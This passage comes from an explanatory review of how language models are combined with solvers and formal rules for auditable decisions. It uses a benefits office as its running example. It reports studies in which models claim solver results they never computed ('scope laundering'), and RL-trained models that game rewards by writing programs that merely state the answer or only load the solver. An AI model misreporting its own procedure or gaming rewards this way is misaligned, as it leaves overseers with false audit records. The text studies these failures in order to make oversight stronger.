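Newer models make far fewer of these errors. Zhang and colleagues gave the same statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 without any tools. The models' translations compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, respectively, and GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83.3% for each. It had accepted only 20.7% of its own translations made without tools. A closer review of the 54 rejected translations found four real errors. The models may have seen the textbooks in training, Claude Opus 5.5 carried out the first stage of the review, and nobody reviewed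 the accepted translations. Still, some of the rejections were clearly the judge's fault, because in nine cases it graded two translations differently although Lean proved them equivalent.

As translators improve, the warnings from an imperfect checker become less useful. Let e be the share of compiled translations that are wrong, m the share of wrong ones that the checker accepts, and f the share of correct ones that it rejects. The proportion of rejections that are real errors is then

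e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

If m and f are both 10%, this proportion is 79% when 30% of translations are wrong, but only 8% when 1% are wrong. In the second case, an official would have to read about eleven false alarms for each real error.

Results from mathematics may also overstate how well translation would work on a benefits manual, because manuals often lack the definitions that textbooks provide. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of agents and concluded that writing the formal specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8–34.2% of translations into a planning language had the right meaning. But the review gave most of the field's main findings its lowest certainty rating, because each rests on only one or two studies.

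### Results the solver never produced

A system can also report a solver's result without having run the solver. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on deciding whether clauses from real confidentiality agreements implied a given statement, contradicted it or did neither. Each model translated the clause and the statement into logic. The researchers ran the translation through Z3, a widely used solver, and separately prompted the model to classify the same translation by running the solver.

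The models often reported that a clause implied or contradicted the statement when Z3 had found neither. Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering, because the model reasons informally and presents its conclusion as the output of a formal procedure. The rate ranged from 15.3% for gpt-oss-120b to 52.5% for Qwen2.5 with 72 billion weights. Leaving out invalid inputs lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%.

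These reported results were also more accurate than Z3's actual results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 83.0%, but only 74.5% when Z3 decided, and DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 64.2%, but only 45.3% when Z3 decided. The other three models showed the same pattern. Faulty code explains part of the difference for some models, since 23.6% of DeepSeek's translations were still unusable after three rounds of repair. Even so, an office that compared the two designs only by accuracy would choose the one with the false formal record.

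This is probably the easiest failure in the pipeline to prevent. The surrounding software can call the solver and write its output straight to the log, so the decision never depends on the model's report. If the office has saved the formal statements, an auditor can also rerun them.

#### Assumptions the contract left out

The same study shows why translating legal text is difficult even for careful people. One clause allowed the recipient to use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". This limits the recipient to purposes stated in the agreement only if the agreement states why the information was disclosed, which a reader might assume. When the researchers relabelled their examples by strict logic, they changed 71 from "implied" to "neither". Their two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels and disagreed mainly about whether a clause needed an extra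 assumption.

Models tended to add unstated assumptions that the text didn't justify. When translating a clause about returning materials on request, one model added permissions and continuing obligations that weren't in the clause. But if a model leaves out every unstated assumption, the solver misses conclusions that any lawyer would accept.

Wang and colleagues suggest having the solver find the smallest set of assumptions that would change its answer, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. In the applicant's case, the solver might report that the result depends on whether the waiver letter covers this deadline, which the official could then check in the file.

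### Checking a translation against a grammar

Many systems check translations with another language model, which may make the same mistake as the first. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, use the English Resource Grammar instead, a large set of grammatical rules that linguists wrote by hand. Software derives the possible readings of a sentence from the grammar and converts them into logic by fixed rules. A solver then compares each reading with the language model's translation by searching for a situation that satisfies

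¬(translation ↔ reading)

which means that one formula is true and the other false. If no such situation exists, the two are equivalent, and the system certifies the translation.

If the grammar could handle the office's rule, this test would catch the dropped exception. The solver would find a late application with a waiver, which is refused under the shortened rule but not under the grammar's translation.

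The system also allows a sentence to have several correct translations. "Every student read a book" might mean that the students all read the same book or that each read a different one, and either translation would pass. The system rejects a translation only after comparing it with every reading it can convert, and abstains if it can't complete the search. Each certificate records the sentence, the translation, the grammatical analysis, the conversion rules and the result of the comparison, so anyone can repeat the check without a language model.

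Clark and Katz tested the system on nearly 50,000 formulas that they had altered in one way, such as by deleting a condition or reversing an implication. It rejected all of them. On a set of longer sentences, the best language-model judge accepted 98.8% of correct translations but rejected only 49.9% of the altered ones. The judges were small models, with about 4 to 7 billion weights, so a leading model might have done much better.

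The researchers then let a reasoning program answer a question only if the system had certified every premise and the question itself. The table compares this approach with using the first translation that ran.

| Dataset | First translation: correct, of all questions | First translation: correct, of those answered | Certified only: correct, of all questions | Certified only: correct, of those answered |
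|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 76.5% | 85.2% | 25.5% | 100% |
| RuleTaker | 85.3% | 88.4% | 70.2% | 100% |
| PrOntoQA | 51.1% | 98.6% | 56.7% | 100% |

The program made no errors when it used only certified translations, but on ProofWriter it left about three quarters of the questions unanswered. One uncertified premise is enough to prevent an answer. This may be acceptable for a benefits office if officials can decide the remaining cases.

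The system would probably abstain more often on an office manual than on these datasets, which consist largely of simple, artificial sentences. It covers a limited part of English, does not recognise synonyms such as "waiver" and "dispensation", and may find thousands of possible analyses for a long sentence. The researchers also used a language model to help write the conversion rules for each dataset, though they tested the rules and then fixed them.

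The system can also certify a reading that nobody intended. In five cases, it accepted a translation of "some A is not P" that means "no A is P". The grammar permits this reading, but English speakers would rarely choose it. If a manual contained the sentence "some late applications are not valid", the system might certify a rule that no late applications are valid.

### Writing the policy in logic once

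The office can reuse one translation of its manual for every applicant. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 translates each policy into logic once. For each case, a second model fills in a fixed list of facts without seeing the full policy, and a solver applies the rules. At the benefits office, the second model would only have to fill in how late the application was and whether the applicant had a waiver.

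They compared this with putting the whole policy in the prompt and asking the model to decide. The ranges show the lowest and highest accuracy among four open models with 8 to 120 billion weights.

| Policy | Cases | Policy in the prompt | Policy as logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 300 | 1–38% | 61–100% |
| Income tax | 300 | 0–7% | 31% |
| Basketball transactions | 216 | 25–39% | 36–50% |
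| Workplace conduct | 300 | 95–96% | 93–97% |

On the first three policies, which depend mostly on objective facts such as the weight of a bag, every model did better with the solver. The solver also made decisions less sensitive to wording. When the researchers rephrased the tax cases, for instance by adding irrelevant details or a frustrated tone, the models with the policy in their prompts got none right, while the logic-based system got 24–29% right. Tone can affect which facts the model extracts, but not how the solver applies the rules to them.

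All four models scored 31% on income tax despite their very different sizes. This suggests that the shared translation of the tax rules limited the score, since it would have caused the same errors whichever model extracted the facts. Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their translations. When a policy is translated only once, a mistake in the translation affects every case the policy applies to, but officials also have to find and correct it only once. If a model translated the manual again for each applicant, the waiver exception might be missing from one decision and present in the next.

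For workplace conduct, the solver brought no consistent benefit. The rules are simple, such as a ban on working under the influence of alcohol. The difficult part is deciding whether someone's behaviour falls under them, and the language model does that when it extracts the facts. Similarly, if the office excused late applications for "good cause", the model would have to decide whether a hospital stay counted. The solver would then apply the rule to good_cause = true, and its trace would explain little more than the single line "refuse = false".

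The solver also found more than one permissible answer in 94 of the 300 airline cases, because the rules did not determine which of a passenger's bags travelled free. The researchers told it to choose the cheapest answer. The airline may well intend that, but it is a policy decision, and an auditor should be able to tell that a programmer made it.

#### Dividing up the judgments

Other systems split the language model's work into smaller pieces that people can check separately. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) turns a company's negotiating policy into logical rules and a set of narrow questions about a contract. A language model answers each question from passages retrieved from the contract, and a program applies the rules to the answers. A reviewer who disagrees with the result can look for the answer that caused it. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a similar design in which small models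 make the individual judgments. It also uses generated counterexamples to find cases where the program departs from the written policy.

*interwhen* (2026) reduces how much code people have to read. A language model writes a formal specification of the policy, a program that enforces it, and a Lean proof that the program matches the specification. People then only need to compare the specification with the original text. This is a sensible division of labour, but the matrix example shows that this comparison is difficult, because a specification can follow the wording of a policy closely and still mean something else.

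### Three questions for the audit record

Systems like these need an audit record that covers both the solver and the language model. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* proposes three questions for such records, based on quality control in drug manufacturing. The table applies them to the benefits office.

| Question | What the record would contain | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
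| Which rule fired, and why at this point? | The formal rule, the values it received and the derivation | Exactly how the solver reached its result |
| What evidence did the model judge, and how? | The waiver letter, the passage the model relied on and its stated reasons | What the model received, but not reliably how it reached its judgment |
| Did the formal constraints hold? | The result of each automatic check | That the output passed those checks |

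The researchers recommend marking which parts of the record the system guarantees and which come from a model and could be wrong. In their example, a language model classifies a manufacturing problem as minor, major or critical. Software can check that the answer is one of these three and that a critical problem triggers a report to the regulator, but not whether the model chose the right category. The benefits office could similarly require every waiver value to be true or false and to cite a document in the file, but an official would still have to read the letter to know whether it covered the deadline.

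For the second question, the office can also use counterfactual substitution, changing the letter to see whether the extracted value changes with it.

All three answers could look satisfactory even with the exception dropped. The record would identify the rule that fired, the model would have read the letter correctly, and every automatic check might have passed. For an appeals officer to catch the error, the record also has to link the formal rule to the sentence in the manual and show who or what compared them, whether an official or a system like FOL-Proof. The officer could then compare "unless the office has granted a waiver" with Late(x) → Refuse(x) and see that the rule omits the waiver exception.

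## Symbols that lose their intended meaning during training

A formal rule can match the manual exactly and still produce a misleading record if its symbols don't mean what their names suggest. Training can cause this mismatch. Suppose the office trains a neural network to read scanned files and report two values, Late and Waiver. A solver refuses an application exactly when Late is true and Waiver is false. The office has thousands of past decisions but no list of who was late or who had a waiver, so it trains the network only to make the solver's decisions match the past ones.

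The network could learn the intended meanings. But it could also learn to report Late only for late applications without a waiver, and never to report a waiver at all:

| Applicant | Intended values | Learned values | Refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time, no waiver | not late, no waiver | not late, no waiver | No |
| On time, waiver | not late, waiver | not late, no waiver | No |
| 41 days late, waiver | late, waiver | not late, no waiver | No |
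| 41 days late, no waiver | late, no waiver | late, no waiver | Yes |

The decisions are the same either way, so testing them cannot reveal the difference. For the applicant with the waiver, the solver's derivation would list her as having filed on time, although she filed 41 days late. If the office later added a rule that a senior official must review every late application, waived or not, the system would leave hers out.

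### Reasoning shortcuts

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call it a reasoning shortcut when a system gives accurate answers that comply with the rules but has attached the wrong meanings to the symbols. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) formally defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning values to the symbols that fits the training answers as well as possible but does not match the true values.

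The way these systems learn explains why shortcuts arise. In a common design, the probability of an answer y for an input x is

p(y | x) = Σ<sub>c</sub> p(c | x)

where each c is one combination of values for the symbols, and the sum runs over the combinations from which the rules derive y. The network supplies p(c | x), and training adjusts it to make the right answer more probable. Three of the four combinations of Late and Waiver lead to no refusal. For an application that the office did not refuse, the sum is the same however the network divides the probability among those three, so training gives it no reason to prefer the true one. More past decisions would not help, because the table already covers every kind of applicant.

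A network can also satisfy a rule of the form "if P, then Q" by always reporting that P is false, as *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes. For example, a network that never reports a waiver would satisfy the rule that every waiver needs a letter on file.

### Three images of digits

In an example from Marra and colleagues, a network reads three images of handwritten digits and learns only from the requirement that the first two digits add up to the third. It can meet this requirement by calling every image 0, because 0 + 0 = 0.

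One correctly labelled image of a 1 would be enough to rule this out if the network gives every image of the same digit the same value and the training data include every sum with a one-digit result. The value for 2 must then be twice the value for 1, and the value for 9 must be nine times the value for 1. Since no value can exceed 9, the value for 1 must be 0 or 1. That leaves only the all-zero reading and the correct one, and the labelled image excludes the all-zero reading. However, a real network might treat that image as an exception. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) proposes one labelled image per digit for a related task in which the sum is a known number.

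Known sums also rule out the all-zero reading, but a few of them may leave other shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues consider a network trained only on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut, because the network must read 5 as 5 to get 10, and the other values then follow from the other sums.

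With the full set of sums, no shortcut remains as long as the network processes each image separately and in the same way. If it processes both images together, it could swap the two digits without changing the sum. Whether a shortcut exists also depends on the rule. A network trained only on whether two binary digits differ can call every 0 a 1 and every 1 a 0 without changing the answer.

### Pedestrians reported as red lights

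A similar confusion could be dangerous in a self-driving car. Marconato and colleagues describe a system that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. If it trains only on correct decisions to stop or go, it may learn to report pedestrians as red lights, since the car has to stop for both. When it stopped for a pedestrian on a road without traffic lights, it would then give a red light as the reason. An engineer could prove that the car always stops when the pedestrian symbol is true, but this would not show that the system reports pedestrians correctly.

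The mistake becomes dangerous if someone installs the same network in an ambulance, which is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. When a person steps onto the road, the network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, and the new rule lets the ambulance drive on.

More examples of ordinary driving would not prevent this, even if they covered every combination of pedestrians and lights. Labels showing which images contain pedestrians and which contain red lights would separate the two symbols. Training on the ambulance's decisions would also help, because in an emergency the pedestrian symbol alone determines whether to stop. But the network could still output the red-light symbol whenever it detected a pedestrian, since that would not change any decision.

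A third option is to add a rule that red and green lights never appear together. A network that labeled pedestrians as red lights would break this rule whenever someone crossed in front of a green light, if the training images included such scenes.

*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) shows such errors in trained systems. In a test of reasoning about stories, one system produced incorrect symbols but reached the right answer. A second system, which got its symbols by prompting a large pre-trained model, extracted the correct ones, but its program could not derive an answer. A test that scored only answers would have favoured the first system, despite its incorrect symbols. The researchers chose their examples from cases where the prompted system had failed, so the examples don't show how common this is.

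### What it costs to fix the meanings

The most direct remedy is to have people label the symbols, for example by recording whether each applicant in the training files had a waiver. This is expensive. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination of symbol values, because a flexible network can learn the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong. The number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no symbol.

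In the results that Marconato and colleagues collected, labels prevented all shortcuts on benchmarks with digits and simple shapes. On a benchmark of real driving images, neither labels nor any of the three other remedies tested there did. A large pre-trained model could supply labels more cheaply, but such models sometimes fail to recognise even basic concepts.

Developers can reduce the amount of labeling by finding out which symbols need it. One method, bears, trains 5 to 10 networks to give the right answers while encouraging them to use the symbols differently. If the office's networks agreed on every decision but disagreed about who had a waiver, the decisions would evidently not determine what Waiver means, so officials could label that symbol first. Agreement about who had a waiver would be weaker evidence that the symbol has its intended meaning, because all the networks might have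 learned the same shortcut.

Developers can also look for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the rules, like the one between pedestrians and red lights, and checks whether the rules allow only one assignment of meanings. Additional background knowledge helps only if it breaks such a symmetry. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) reports that information about how concepts relate improved results only where it resolved an ambiguity left by the answers.

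People can also correct the symbols while the system is in use. Marra and colleagues point out that these corrections can improve both the current prediction and later training, but only if people understand the symbols. Somebody also has to notice the error. An applicant who is wrongly refused may appeal, but a shortcut produces correct decisions, so officials have little reason to open the file and see that the network recorded a late application as on time.

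### Prolog programs that only state the answer

A language model has already learned from ordinary text what "waiver" and "pedestrian" mean, so it probably avoids some of these confusions. But when developers reward it mainly for right answers, the model may leave almost nothing for the solver to compute, as in the Prolog experiment by Mellgren and colleagues. They used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 on 1,750 arithmetic word problems.

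For each problem, the model wrote out its reasoning in prose and then a Prolog program. The researchers compared three reward schemes:

- **Answer rewards** mainly rewarded correct results, with smaller amounts for Prolog syntax and the required format.
- **Similarity rewards** added credit for programs that resembled a reference solution.
- **Structure rewards** also gave credit for programs that represented the problem in separate parts, and reduced that credit if the program simply stated a number. Correctness counted for more as training went on.

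In one problem, Louise needs 60 cakes and has already baked some. A model trained with answer rewards worked out in seven steps of prose that she had 10 left to bake. It then wrote a Prolog program whose only rule was C = 10. The program ran correctly, but an auditor who read it would learn nothing about how the model reached 10.

To measure this, the researchers counted a program as structurally valid if it contained at least one arithmetic constraint and at least one predicate (a named fact or relation) besides the one that returns the answer. They also tried several prompts. One required the model to store every number in the problem as a named fact, one prescribed a fixed layout, and one added an instruction to review the reasoning. The table shows results on 375 test problems. Where the model had up to 20 attempts, the software stopped at the first program that returned a number, right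 or wrong.

| Prompt | Reward | Attempts | Correct answers | Structurally valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named facts | Answer | 1 | 34.40% | 49.60% |
| Named facts | Answer | Up to 20 | 66.93% | 94.67% |
| Named facts | Structure | Up to 20 | 62.40% | 90.40% |
| Fixed layout | Answer | Up to 20 | 89.87% | 1.60% |
| Fixed layout | Structure | Up to 20 | 83.73% | 89.60% |
| Layout and review | Answer | Up to 20 | 88.53% | 1.33% |
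| Layout and review | Structure | Up to 20 | 87.73% | 91.47% |

Allowing more attempts raised structural validity for the named-facts prompt from 49.60% to 94.67% and nearly doubled accuracy. Mellgren and colleagues attribute the rise in validity to structure rewards, but in their results table both figures come from the model trained with answer rewards.

The effect of the reward is much clearer with the other two prompts. With the fixed layout, structure rewards raised structural validity from under 2% to almost 90%, and accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points. With the added review, validity rose just as much, but the model solved only three fewer of the 375 problems. When the model had a single attempt, accuracy fell by 21 points with the fixed layout but only 2.4 with the review. The trade-off between accuracy and auditability evidently depends heavily on the prompt and the number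 of attempts. The researchers kept the random seeds fixed, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

Structural validity is also a low standard. A program could store cakes_left(10) as a fact and set the answer equal to it. It would pass the check and avoid the penalty for stating a number directly, even though all the reasoning would still be in the prose.

### Whether larger models will do better

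Larger models should lose less accuracy when they write full programs, because some of the small model's errors came from difficulty with Prolog. Mellgren and colleagues cite earlier results in which GPT-4 solved 95.2% of problems by writing Prolog and 92.0% by reasoning in prose. But a more capable model can also solve more problems in prose, and rewarding only right answers does little to make it put its reasoning in the program, so a larger model alone probably won't solve the problem.

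A better reward might. Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion weights on logic puzzles that ask whether a list of conditions can all be true together. The puzzles' creators had generated each one from a formula, so a solver could check whether the model's own formula was logically equivalent. An equivalent formula earned as much as a correct answer. The results for the larger model were:

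| Reward for equivalent formulas | Correct answers | Equivalent formulas |
|---|---|---|
| No | 91.2% | 80.6% |
| Yes | 97.2% | 94.0% |

Here accuracy and auditability improved together. Without the equivalence reward, some of the model's programs only loaded the solver and printed a message saying so, which was enough to earn the small reward for using the solver. The gap between 91.2% and 80.6% also suggests that at least about a tenth of the answers were right despite a wrong formula, which can easily happen when every answer is yes or no.

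The two studies differ in tasks and rewards as well as model size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. The equivalence reward also requires a correct formula for every training puzzle and a list matching the formula's variables to things in the text. If the office had such a formula for its own rule, it could run the formula directly. The training would be more useful if the skill carried over to rules nobody has formalised. Sun and Meel found that their model reached 59.9% accuracy on other kinds of puzzles, compared with 47.9% for a model trained to use tools without the equivalence reward, but they did not report how often their model's formulas for those puzzles were correct.

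### Rules that act only during training

Developers sometimes use a rule as a penalty in training and then discard it. A common version, the semantic loss, is

penalty = −log Σ<sub>c</sub> p(c | x)

with the same sum as before, over the combinations of symbols that fit the rule and the known answer. Suppose the office refused an application. The only combination that fits is late with no waiver. If the network gives Late a probability of 0.9 and Waiver 0.2, and treats them as independent, the sum is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the penalty is 0.33. If it gives Waiver 0.8, the sum falls to 0.18 and the penalty rises to 1.71. Training adds this penalty to the ordinary loss, so the network learns to avoid combinations that break the rule.

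After training, the network outputs the decision directly, without using the rule. This makes it faster and reduces the memory it needs, but it leaves no derivation to read and no guarantee that a new decision will follow the rule. The penalty doesn't prevent reasoning shortcuts either, because it contains the same sum, which doesn't distinguish the true combination from the others that fit.

Marra and colleagues see explicit rules as advantageous because people can inspect how the symbols lead to a prediction. In the office's original system, an official could correct a wrong value and rerun the rule. A network trained with the penalty may also report values for Late and Waiver, but its decision doesn't have to follow from them. If the official corrected one of these values, the decision would stay the same.

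### Symbols that the decision depends on

*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* turns this difference into a requirement for the checkpoints it proposes. People must be able to read a symbolic state, and the later computation must depend on it, so that changing its value changes what follows. In the paper's example, a customer-service system calculates a refund before paying it. A person can check and correct the amount at that point, and the system then pays the corrected sum.

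The values reported by the penalty-trained network fail this test, but Steerling-8B's named concepts pass it because the model's word scores depend on them. The program for Louise's cakes passes only in a very limited sense. Changing 10 to 12 changes the answer, but the program has no place to correct an earlier step, such as counting the cakes she baked today. The paper therefore requires several checkpoints within the computation.

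Few existing systems could meet this standard outside a narrow domain. According to the paper, most neurosymbolic models combine a small network with rules for one kind of task, and nobody has built a set of symbols broad enough for a general-purpose language model. Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down general knowledge by hand, never reached that scope.

A decision can also depend on a symbol that has the wrong meaning. The driving system's decision depends on its red-light symbol, so if an engineer set that symbol to false while a pedestrian was crossing, the car would drive on. To discover the confusion, the engineer would have to change the scene instead, for example by showing the network a pedestrian on a road with no traffic lights and checking which symbol it sets to true. Similarly, the benefits office could add a waiver letter to a late application and check whether the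 network changes Waiver to true or, as in the shortcut, Late to false.
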